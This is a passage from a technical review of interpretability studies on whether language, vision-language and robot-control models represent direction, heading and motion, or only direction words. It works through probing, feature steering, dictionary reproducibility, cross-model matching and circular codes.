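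Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 61% for Gemma 4 12B and 71% for people.

### Turn-tracking in larger models

The failures of a 7-billion-parameter model that has to answer with one letter don't show the limit of what current models can do. Measuring that limit requires a test whose answers depend on the heading, and some tests that mention turns can be answered without tracking it.

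In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) tested 28 models on questions about someone moving along the shore of a lake or an island. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 92%. In some questions the person turns around, but this never changes the answer, because someone on the east shore of a lake, for example, has the lake to the west whichever way they face.

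In November 2026, Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues used the same questions in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* The small model Gemma 3 1B scored 4.4%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight directions. About 72% of its errors repeated a direction from the question. After further training on a carefully varied set of similar questions, it scored 100%.

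Andreakis and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model matching sentence patterns, and one of their tests supports this. After training only on the basic lake question, the model got every island question wrong because it still gave the direction opposite the shore. It could reach 100% by learning when to reverse the shore direction and when to repeat it, without representing a heading.

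*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, March 2026) sets a task that requires keeping track of heading. An agent starts at (0, 0), facing along the y-axis, and receives instructions such as "right 2, forward 1". It turns right and takes two steps, then takes one more in the same direction, ending at (3, 0). A model that ignored the turn would answer (2, 1).

The models could reason in writing and had one worked example. On 100 two-dimensional problems, Qwen2.5-72B reached the right place 49% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Gemini 3 Pro 100%. Gemini also solved longer routes, fractional steps and turns that didn't line up with the grid. It did less well when it had to follow a route and then describe how two block structures were arranged. On that task, its spatial terms had an average overlap of 0.62 with the correct ones.

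In their reasoning, the weaker models often worked out the new heading correctly but then moved as if the agent still faced its original direction. In one case, GPT-4o had the agent facing left along the x-axis and concluded that a right turn would make it face right along the same axis. That would be correct only if the agent had been facing up the y-axis, as it was at the start.

Training and written reasoning also affect performance, along with model size. Sidhu and Hockenmaier raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33% to 82% by training it on examples with written reasoning. In the room task, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 70% to 97%. But reasoning lowered the text-only Qwen3-32B's score on five-turn problems from 56% to 39%. Yang and colleagues limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some of it short.

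A model that reasons in writing can also track its heading without keeping a separate internal record, because once it has written "I am now facing west", it can read the heading from its own text at the next turn. Gemini's perfect score therefore shows that it can track turns, but not that it has the internal heading variable that An and colleagues failed to find in smaller models. Researchers could look for this variable by probing a capable open model after each turn, before it has written the new heading.

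## Spatial features in models that see or control robots

Text conveys movement through words, so a feature that seems to represent movement could always be representing the words instead. A video can show movement without words, such as a circle crossing the screen. In models that control robots, researchers can also measure a feature's effect on physical movement. If steering with an "upward motion" feature makes an arm lift a toy higher, the feature does more than promote the word "up", although the model may have learned to link the feature to arm movement during its robot training.

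A vision-language model has an image encoder, a language model, and a small network between them that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process like tokens. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements.

### Movement in video

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-Video-7B short videos of one object moving left, right, up or down, and asked which way it moved. Every question listed all four directions in random order, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the wording. The object's start and end points also varied, so its position in a single frame was a poor clue to its direction. The researchers trained linear probes to read the direction at several stages of the model's processing.

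| Stage | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Output of the image encoder | 99.8% |
| After conversion for the language model | 96.5% |
| Image tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Last token of the question, inside the language model | 95.3% |
| The model's own answers | 27.6% |

Guessing would get 25%. The score at the image tokens is unsurprising, because the encoder has already supplied the direction. The score at the last token of the question is more informative, because that is a text token, so attention must have brought the direction there from the video. Word detection can't explain that score, since the words don't indicate the direction.

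The model evidently has a signal for motion but doesn't connect it to the right answer. Features for "up" have the opposite problem, since they are clearly linked to the word but it's unclear whether they are linked to motion.

Training on 100,000 simple synthetic videos raised the model's accuracy on similar videos to 99.7%. On cutouts of real objects moving across natural scenes, its answers were still 12.1 points less accurate than the probe. Lee and colleagues computed a vector for each direction of motion from average activations. After training, the vectors from different kinds of video pointed almost the same way in late layers, with cosines above 0.9, but they were shorter for the more complex videos. Restoring their length recovered much of the lost accuracy.

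A shared vector for leftward motion is consistent with a situation feature. However, the vectors may partly represent the answer phrase the model is about to choose, because they come from the token where it answers, and training taught it to choose among the same phrases for every video.

### Llama features after training on images

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for spatial features in LLaVA-More, which combines an image encoder with Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the Llama Scope dictionaries for the text-only model and trained them further on activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Each feature kept its number, so they could compare its direction before and after:

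c = cos(d_before, d_after)

They kept features that were active on the image questions and had a c in the lowest quarter, about 5% of the total. They call these features vision-preferring, but they measured activity at text tokens, so a feature that responds to the words of the question could qualify. The change in direction may also partly reflect the new data, since the dictionaries' data changed from ordinary text to short questions at the same time as the model changed.

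Naghashyar and colleagues looked for spatial features by selecting questions that contained words such as "left", "above" or "behind" and finding features that were active more often on these than on questions in general. A detector for the word "left" would pass this test, so they then replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and discarded features that stopped responding. This removes detectors for a single direction word, but a feature for spatial vocabulary in general could still pass by responding to "positions".

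They then removed one feature's direction at a time from the activations at text tokens, leaving the image tokens unchanged. They tested the model on Visual Spatial Reasoning, a dataset that requires judging whether a caption correctly describes how objects in a picture are arranged. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the eleven features in their full results.

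| Relation | Captions with that relation | General visual questions | Captions, after removing a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| across from | −13.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| left of | −10.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| at the right side of | −10.0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| at the back of | −5.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

In their summary, Naghashyar and colleagues report an average drop of 9 to 16 points on spatial relations and at most 1 point on general questions. The individual drops in the full results are somewhat lower, from 5.9 to 15.5 points.

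The model clearly uses these features, but the result doesn't show what they represent. The caption "The cat is above the chair" contains the relation word, and the removal affected only text tokens. Removing a detector for the word "above" could therefore produce the same drop by making the caption harder for the model to process. The comparison with general questions also favours a large difference, because each feature was tested on the captions that activated it most strongly.

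Features at text tokens can still carry information from the picture. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that these models add a code for an object's location to the activation at the object's word, then use that activation to reason about the object. Naghashyar and colleagues also traced their features back to a few middle-layer attention heads that focused on relevant parts of the picture, by comparing each picture with an average of many pictures. Because the average contains no recognisable objects, the comparison can't separate how the objects are arranged from which objects are there.

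A stricter test would keep the caption the same and change the picture. For example, the caption "The cat is above the chair" could be paired with a picture of the cat on the chair and then with one of the cat under it. A feature that detects only the word "above" would respond equally at that word in both cases, while a feature that represents the arrangement would respond differently.

Most of the relations are static, and none of the eleven features in the full removal results concerns movement. One feature in layer 16 responded to captions about which way something faces, which is closer to heading, but it isn't among those eleven.

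### Switching on "slow" and "up" in a robot

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot model's vectors for words like "slow" affect how it moves. Their method uses the MLP in each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The input x determines the weights fᵢ, but each vector wᵢ stays the same. Multiplying wᵢ by the model's output vectors gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as in Neuronpedia's lists of promoted words. One vector's top tokens were all spellings of "up". Häon and colleagues grouped vectors by their top words rather than by the inputs that activate them, and steered the model by setting all the weights in a group to a fixed value α.

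In simulation, they steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten household tasks with ten attempts each. They switched on 10 or 20 vectors at a time, at several strengths. The robot's hand moved 27.7% farther on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% farther in some settings. The standardised differences ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison apparently went slightly the wrong way.

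Häon and colleagues also tested vectors for "up". The average displacement along the y axis was 0.098 with vectors from all layers, 0.086 with vectors from the second half of the model and 0.007 with vectors from the first half. The simulator normally uses z for height, so unless they relabelled the axes, they measured sideways movement.

The physical test used another model, π0-FAST, on a UR5 robot arm. Häon and colleagues first trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at three heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then switched on six vectors at a time and ran ten trials per condition.

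| Condition | Height task | Speed task |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" or "slow" vectors | lowest paths | slowest movements |
| "High" or "fast" vectors | similar to no steering | similar to no steering |
| Six random vectors | similar to no steering | similar to no steering |
| Word added to the instruction | weaker effect than steering | weaker effect than steering |

The speed results are based on movements the model proposed. At each step, Häon and colleagues calculated the next action under every condition but had the arm execute only the unsteered one. In the height task, the arm did carry out the steered actions.

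### From the word to the movement

Häon and colleagues chose these vectors only for the words they resemble, yet the vectors had some predictable effect on the arm's movement. So the robot model connects at least some words with physical quantities.

Part of the connection may be direct, because OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce actions as special tokens in the same vocabulary as ordinary words, and some vectors promote both. One of the six "slow" vectors has four action tokens among its top ten, and one of the "fast" vectors has two. Switching on such a vector makes particular movements more likely, which doesn't require a general idea of slowness. Those tokens had no link to movement before the robot training, so the training must have created that part of the connection.

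Also, three of the six vectors in the "slow" group mainly promote "safe", so the group may have made the robot cautious instead of slow. Both groups that worked on the arm made it either rise less or move less per step, so any disturbance that weakened the model's movements might look the same. The random vectors are evidence against this explanation, but there was only one random set. Testing whether "slow" vectors also lower the arm's path, and whether "low" vectors also slow it down, would show how specific the effects are.

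It is unclear why "high" and "fast" had no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model's normal movements may already be high and fast. But the demonstrations included equal numbers of low, medium and high paths, so it isn't obvious why the unsteered model would favour the high ones.

### "Left" in a navigation model

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to DualVLN, a model that follows route instructions through buildings. Turning left changes the robot's heading, so this is closer to the turn tasks than moving an arm is. DualVLN builds on Qwen2.5-VL and expresses moves as arrow symbols, which a second network turns into a path. Even so, vectors that promote the words "forward", "left" and "right" were about as common in DualVLN as in the original Qwen2.5-VL.

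The researchers strengthened the vectors for one direction while suppressing those for another, and counted the resulting moves over five episodes.

| Move | Change with "forward" strengthened and "turn" suppressed | Change with "left" strengthened and "right" suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | +3.2% | +0.8% |
| Right turn | −0.8% | −3.0% |
| Left turn | −19.3% | +7.8% |

The relevant changes are all in the expected direction, but they differ in size. Suppressing "turn" reduced left turns by almost a fifth but hardly affected right turns. The smaller changes could be chance, because this experiment had five episodes and no reported result for random vectors.

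The vectors might also work without representing turns. Ordinary text associates "left" with "←", as the experiments with arrows and verbs illustrated, so a vector that promotes the word could also promote the symbol, and the second network would then produce the turn. A better control would be to describe a left turn without the word "left", as in "face the window beside you", and check whether the same vectors become active.

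Makowski and colleagues also changed the instructions given to DualVLN and three other navigation models. When they deleted groups of words, only 34% to 51% of the words with the largest effect on the next move were in the part of the instruction that people had marked as relevant. When they replaced words with antonyms, starting from the beginning of the instruction, two models' decisions late in the route stayed stable until the replacements reached the later part of the instruction. This suggests that those two models keep track of which part of the instruction applies. The other two showed no such pattern.

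### Directions found without words

Researchers can also start from the movement. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define the target as a physical quantity, such as a coordinate of the robot's position, and ask what its value will be after a planned series of actions. For a state x and actions u, the prediction has the form

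future value ≈ λ(x) · γ(u)

where λ(x) is the model's activation and γ(u) is a probe that depends on the actions. A single fixed probe would be enough for the current position, but the future position also depends on what the robot does next. In OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, linear probing and steering held up well against much more flexible nonlinear methods. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise chooses its features in advance, so it can check them against known values instead of relying on labels.

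*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trains dictionaries on about 52 million activations from the robot model MolmoAct2, without choosing in advance which quantity to look for. Each feature is a small block of directions, usually three, instead of a single direction. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need many features to cover the positions of a robot's hand, each responding to a small region, while one block can cover the whole range. The block's overall strength indicates whether the feature is present, and the balance among its three numbers indicates where the hand is.

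To test such features, the study placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and edited the activations to make the robot reach for the other. The picture and the instruction stayed the same. In layer 3, editing about two blocks at the object's name reproduced 84% of the effect of patching the whole activation. In layer 23, editing one block at the token from which the model reads its action reproduced 99.7% of that effect.

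An edit can therefore change the reach through the object's name or, much later in the model, through something closer to the target's location. The late edit is good evidence that the model uses a spatial variable, one that nobody chose for its resemblance to a word. It is weaker evidence that the variable needs three dimensions, because one ordinary feature reproduced 98.2% of the effect at the same place. The test had only two possible targets, so it may require only a single direction between them.

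### Do robots follow the wording?

A robot that reaches for the right object may not have understood the instruction, since the scene often makes the task obvious. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, told the robot model π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on one set of tasks, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on a set where the scene left the goal unclear. Probes could identify the kind of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in all five language-based models they tested, so the models represented this information but didn't always act on it. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT went for the right object in only 4.7% of cases when the instruction conflicted with what the scene suggested.

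Grant and colleagues also argue that π0.5 stores movements as paths to fixed coordinates. They recorded its activations during one task and inserted them during another, and the robot followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In 50 trials with a physical arm, they moved the original object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm still went to the old location every time.

But they inserted the activations at layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, at every token that represents an action. If the numbering starts at zero, these are the last two layers, so the insertion is close to copying the finished movement. The arm would then return to the old location no matter how the model normally represents space. Inserting activations from earlier layers would better test whether the model has stored a place, an object or a plan.

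Direction words affect robot models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, reversed words such as "left" in "the left plate", but did not change "up" in "pick up", where it isn't a direction. They compared these reversals with using synonyms, naming absent objects and deleting the instruction. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers.

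The result is fairly reliable for GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effects from gradients, and their estimates correlated at 0.95 with the effects measured by actual activation patching. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and actual patching gave the opposite sign for reversed directions. The direction results also come from fewer tasks, since many instructions contain no direction word.

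Even GR00T's sensitivity to the instruction doesn't show that it understands it. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the predicted movement was from the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly switched to the right plate and one that moved at random could get similar scores. The phrase "the left plate" also specifies which plate to use, not which way to move. An instruction such as "push the plate to the left", with the plate in the middle of the table, would test the direction of movement directly.

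### What could hold in a text-only model

A model doesn't need a camera or a robot to have vectors that promote "slow" or "left". Häon and colleagues found recognisable word patterns about as often in π0 as in the vision-language model it came from, and text-only models have the same kind of MLP vectors. A text-only model could also learn to associate "left" with an arrow, but it couldn't learn which action token moves a robot arm slowly, because that depends on the robot's demonstrations.

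It is harder to tell whether the Llama features came from text or image training. Naghashyar and colleagues selected the features that changed most during image training, so they are a poor guide to Llama before that training. Because the features kept their numbers, researchers could find the original versions and run them on the text-only model with the same captions. Image training would have contributed little to a feature that already distinguished "The cat is above the chair" from "The chair is above the cat" in that model.

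The motion signal in LLaVA-Video depends on vision in a more basic way, because the image encoder had already extracted the direction before the language model received any input. The same is probably true of hand positions in MolmoAct2, which receives the robot's own state as input. These signals show that a language model can carry and use spatial information it is given, but they don't show what it would learn from text.

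Spatial features in models that see or control robots could still help to test text features. Researchers could train a probe for direction on a language model's activations as it processes silent videos. They could then apply the probe while the same model reads a description that puts a window on the right, followed by "The ball rolled from the window to the door". Because the videos contain no words, the probe could not rely on words shared with the text. If it identified leftward motion in the text, the model would be representing seen and described movement in a similar way. A failure would be less informative, because the model might not have worked out the direction from the description.

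## Agreement across models, languages and dictionaries

The table below lists the main experiments so far that looked inside a model.

| Case | Model and size | What it tested | Direction words in the input | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia labels | GPT-2 small (124M), Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | nothing beyond the labels | unknown | none |
| Human ratings of words | BERT, GPT-2 and similar models | motion | probably in some sentences | none |
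| One sentence pattern | Llama 3.2 3B | location | yes | steering |
| One grid in six formats | Llama 3.1 8B | location | yes | silencing units |
| Drawn grids | GPT-OSS-20B | location | symbols gave the layout | patching |
| Walks on a grid | GPT-2 design (124M), trained from scratch | location | yes | zeroing, patching |
| Routes through Manhattan | 48-layer model, trained from scratch | location, bearing to the goal | yes | removal, steering |
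| Robot programs | model trained from scratch | location and heading, scored together | yes | none |
| Turns and spatial programs | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B | location, heading | yes | patching, ablation |
| Turning in a room | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | heading | yes | patching |
| Everyday direction problems | Gemma 4 12B and others | heading and landmarks | yes | patching, silencing heads |
| Silent videos | LLaVA-Video-7B | motion | only as answer options | rescaling activations |
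| Captions of pictures | LLaVA-More (8B) | location | yes | ablation |
| Robot arms | OpenVLA (7B), π0-FAST | motion | not for the physical arm | steering |

No row combines an ordinary text model, motion described without direction words, and an intervention. That combination would most directly test whether a model represents motion beyond direction words.

The experiments agree most about location. Probes recovered some information about it from every model tested, though the words alone could often explain the score. Researchers could not read heading from Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3 8B, and had difficulty reading it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Manhattan model encodes direction as the bearing to the goal, not as a heading. The intervention results are less consistent. Editing the position encoded in the Manhattan model changed its route, but silencing the position units in Llama 3.1 8B had little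 effect.

The rows are also less independent than they look. Three of them involve Llama 3.1 8B or a model built on it. When two models are tested on the same questions, a shortcut in the questions can also make them agree. Qwen and Llama had nearly the same probe scores on the relation task, but counting words would produce a similar score with any model.

### What it means for a result to carry over

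A result about direction can carry over in four ways, which need different evidence.

| What carries over | What researchers have to do |
|---|---|
| A finding, to another model | repeat the experiment |
| A feature, to another model | find a counterpart that responds to the same texts |
| A feature, to a second dictionary for the same model | find a feature with nearly the same direction |
| A feature, to another language | test it on texts that mean the same |

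Two models can support the same finding without sharing any features. For example, both might track a walker's position, while one stores coordinates and the other stores distances from the walls.

A feature can also recur widely and still be lexical. Any model of English has to process the word "up", so a detector for it should appear in most models and dictionaries. Recurrence shows that a feature isn't an accident of one training run, but not that it represents motion.

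### Matching features between two models

Researchers can't directly compare the directions of features from different models, because the activations have different lengths and their coordinates have no common meaning. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead matched features by when they are active. They ran two models on the same text and correlated the strength of every feature i in model A with that of every feature j in model B, over all tokens t:

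r(i, j) = corr(zᵢᴬ(t), zⱼᴮ(t))

Each feature's partner is the feature that has the highest correlation with it. The method only works for models that split text into the same tokens, so it can't compare GPT-2 with Gemma.

The team then dropped pairs that responded most strongly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

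To compare the whole dictionaries, Lan and colleagues tested whether the remaining pairs were arranged similarly in both models. SVCCA finds the weighted sums of coordinates in each model that correlate most strongly across the pairs. RSA calculates the distance between every two features in each model and measures whether features that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other.

For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.3 on SVCCA in a later layer, with 7% of pairs remaining. The selected features have related arrangements, but the low RSA values mean that individual distances agree only weakly. A control with a randomly initialised Pythia model gave very low scores, which suggests that the similarity depends on what the models learned.

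These results provide little evidence about motion. Lan and colleagues also tested eight groups of features, for time, the calendar, people, nature, emotions, month names, countries and biology, but none for motion or direction. The list for time includes "fall" and "spring", but as seasons.

The groups are also based on words. A feature joined a group if its strongest activations included one of the group's keywords. The most common keyword among the emotion features was "free". A motion group built this way would collect features for words like "up" and "climb", and a high score would show that two models arrange those word features similarly.

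The filters would probably remove some situation features. A feature for upward motion might respond most strongly at the full stop after "The diver rose to the surface", once the sentence has described the whole event, and the punctuation filter would discard it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that features at punctuation marks may carry information about the preceding words.

Rare features are another problem. The comparison of the two Llama models used 10,000 tokens. Llama's "spatial movement or direction" feature is active on 0.074% of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, so it would be active on about seven of those 10,000. Among tens of thousands of candidates, an unrelated feature could easily correlate with it by chance.

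Even with plenty of text, a word detector can look like a match for a situation feature, because people often use "up" to describe upward motion. Suppose that in 10,000 passages, model A's detector for "up" is active in 100 and model B's feature for upward motion is active in 100, with 60 passages in common (all invented). Treating each feature as either on or off, the correlation is

r = (0.006 − 0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.60

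On the five sentences from the start of the report, the word detector responds to all but "She climbed the ladder", and the situation feature responds only to the sentences about the ladder and the stairs, so their correlation is −0.61. Researchers matching motion features should therefore calculate correlations on sentences that separate the word from the motion, as well as on ordinary text.

Similar labels are weaker evidence than correlated activations. Cho and colleagues found that 24% of GPT-2's single-token features had a counterpart in Gemma with a similar label, which they describe as agreement between explanations, not between features. The distinction matters because features with similar labels can differ even within GPT-2, where two features have almost the same label about physical movement but one can't use context at all.

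### Dictionaries that differ only in their random start

A feature should at least reappear when researchers train a second dictionary on the same model. They can then compare feature directions, because both dictionaries describe the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired features one-to-one to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

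By this standard, two dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they calculated how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match:

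p = dictionaries with a match / 95

The average was about 75%. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The average is fairer to compare with the figures for Pythia and Llama, but it still reflects a looser standard, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and allowed several features to have the same match. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

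The matching rule matters especially for directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features by the absolute value of their cosine. If one dictionary had a feature for upward motion and another had a feature for downward motion that pointed exactly the opposite way, this rule would count them as the same feature.

Unstable features were more often tied to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. But the stable features also included detectors for single words and groups of synonyms, so a stable feature can still be lexical.

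A convincing label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary either. One of Paulo and Belrose's features had a label about country names in court citations that scored 0.87 out of 1 on detection, but the cosine similarity between the feature and its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features reappeared, but some labels still scored well. None of the five labelled features from Neuronpedia has a published measure of how often it recurs.

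Two recent results seem to conflict on whether unstable features matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features whose removal did the most damage were the least reproducible. Across five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

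Delisle and Tan trace this to a few very large values in the activations, which make one direction account for most of the variance. Top-k dictionaries can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and removing one feature from a combination disrupts the rest. Both results can be right because these features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. They dominate the top of the ranking, even though a typical unstable feature matters little.

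Researchers who pick "motion features" by how much damage removing them causes could therefore pick some of these by mistake. The risk depends on the model and the dictionary. With Top-k dictionaries, the 50 most damaging features had a match in another dictionary 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 6% in Qwen2.5 7B. With ReLU dictionaries and a sparsity penalty, they had a match 97% of the time in both models.

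How a dictionary is trained also affects what its features appear to do. Cho and colleagues found larger differences between families of dictionaries than between models of different sizes within a family. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all of its dictionaries started from the same seed, so agreement between them may partly result from the shared seed.

### The same questions in three languages

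*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, the study of turns and spatial programs, asked equivalent questions in English, Chinese and Arabic. An and colleagues report that some of the model's most frequently active features are shared across the languages, but far fewer of the features with the most causal influence on the answer are. They conclude that the model uses different internal mechanisms to reach similar results in different languages. They give no overlap figures and don't explain how they matched features between languages.

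The low overlap between languages could mean that the model represents space differently in each language, but it fits a lexical explanation at least as well. A feature that detects the English word "left" would not activate on a Chinese question, so if the model answers by relying on direction words, its most influential features should differ between languages.

The higher overlap among frequent features may have little to do with space. Every question has four options marked with letters, and the program questions contain many numbers. Features for option letters and digits would therefore be frequently active in all three languages.

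An and colleagues' separate dictionaries, each trained on fewer than half a million tokens, could also create differences that aren't in the model. In Lan and colleagues' comparisons, only 2% to 4% of feature pairs remained after filtering when the dictionaries were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 20% to 30% when they were trained on about 8 billion. Dictionary quality also varied by language, with an average squared error on the relation task of 0.14 in English, 0.25 in Arabic and 0.80 in Chinese.

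These dictionaries still explain more than 99.6% of the variance, but that figure may be misleading. For Delisle and Tan's own Qwen2.5 7B dictionaries, the variance outside the dominant direction was only about 0.1% of the total, so they explained 99.96% overall while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the proportions are similar here, the English dictionary for the relation task, also at 99.96%, would miss about a third of that variance, and the Chinese one, at 99.65%, might have captured little of it. The layers and texts differ, so this is only a rough estimate.

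The ranking by causal influence is also uncertain. An and colleagues estimated influence by multiplying a feature's strength by the gradient of the output. In the robot model π0.5, similar gradient estimates barely correlated with the measured effects of patching. Qwen performed close to chance on the turn task, so the most influential features there may have been unrelated to finding the right answer.

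The wording of the questions seems to have lowered the probe scores in Chinese and Arabic. For relations, Qwen's R² was 0.37 in English, 0.24 in Chinese and 0.26 in Arabic, and Llama's was 0.38, 0.25 and 0.27. Two separately trained models would be unlikely to have such similar drops unless something about the questions caused them.

As a simple control, researchers could train two English dictionaries with different seeds on different questions. If their most influential features overlapped no more than those for English and Chinese, the difference between the English and Chinese features could not be attributed to language. Researchers could also avoid dictionaries by training a probe on English relation questions and testing it on Chinese ones. The relation words share no spelling, so success would mean that the model represents the relations similarly in both languages. That representation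 could still encode just the meaning of each word, so the questions should require combining several relations, and the probe should outperform a baseline that counts translated words.

### Directions on a circle

All of this matching assumes that one feature stands for one thing. That assumption may not hold for heading, which is circular. A model could represent heading as a circle in a two-dimensional plane, with nearby headings at nearby points.

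Language models do arrange some other cyclical quantities in this way. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested which shape best fits a model's activations for dates, times and durations. They started with the distances dᵢⱼ that points would have on a given shape, and fitted a linear projection W to reproduce those distances from the activations x. The error on new examples is

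S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A circle fitted dates best in Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. When the question was about seasons, separate clusters fitted best in all three. Adding noise to the fitted dimensions harmed the models' answers, while the same noise in random dimensions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that a finding about shape can hold across model families, and showing this doesn't require matching individual features.

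The same method could test heading. On a circle of radius 1, two headings that differ by an angle Δ are 2 sin(Δ/2) apart, so north is 1.41 from east and 2 from south. If the model instead represented the four directions as unrelated clusters, all the distances would be equal. The shapes would be hard to tell apart with only four compass points, so the test should include many intermediate headings.

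If a model represents headings as a circle, comparing dictionaries one feature at a time would be misleading. Features can't have negative strengths, so a dictionary needs at least three to cover a full circle. Suppose one dictionary has features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest features are 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The two dictionaries would count as sharing none of these features, although both could rebuild every heading exactly.

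Labels for the features would also mislead. If east is 0° and north is 90°, someone might label the first dictionary's 0° feature "facing east". But that dictionary has to represent north by combining this feature at a strength of 0.58 with the 120° feature at 1.15. The "east" feature would therefore respond to a traveller facing north, and that response would look like a mistake.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same problem in artificial data. When they placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane, the dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features differed between dictionaries but covered much the same region of activation space. Comparing the planes or regions that groups of features cover would therefore be a better test for heading than comparing features one at a time.

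In practice, dictionaries break up curved structures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations for temperatures, colours, years and days of the week lie along curves or surfaces. In all five dictionary designs it tested, many partly overlapping features covered each structure. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives a temperature example in which one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. The labels for these two features are accurate but don't show the temperature scale that connects them.

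To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues modelled which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This recovered known structures for temperature and colour, while comparing the features' directions in activation space did not. The method might group features for north, east, south and west because a traveller faces only one way at a time, but features that only detect those four words would also exclude each other, since a token can be only one of them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to test the group on headings that the text implies through turns but never names.

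An and colleagues failed to find heading in Qwen and Llama, and a missed circular code can't explain that result. Their probe treated heading as a point on a circle, so it would have detected a circular code even if a dictionary had split that code among dozens of features.

### Larger models

Most of the internal evidence comes from small open models. The text models in the first table have at most about 20 billion parameters, and many of the experiments used models with 8 billion or fewer. These experiments require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models. The evidence described so far on movement and heading in those leading models is behavioural, such as Gemini 3 Pro's perfect score on routes with turns. The internal experiments on Claude models described earlier concern other subjects, including code errors and verb tense.

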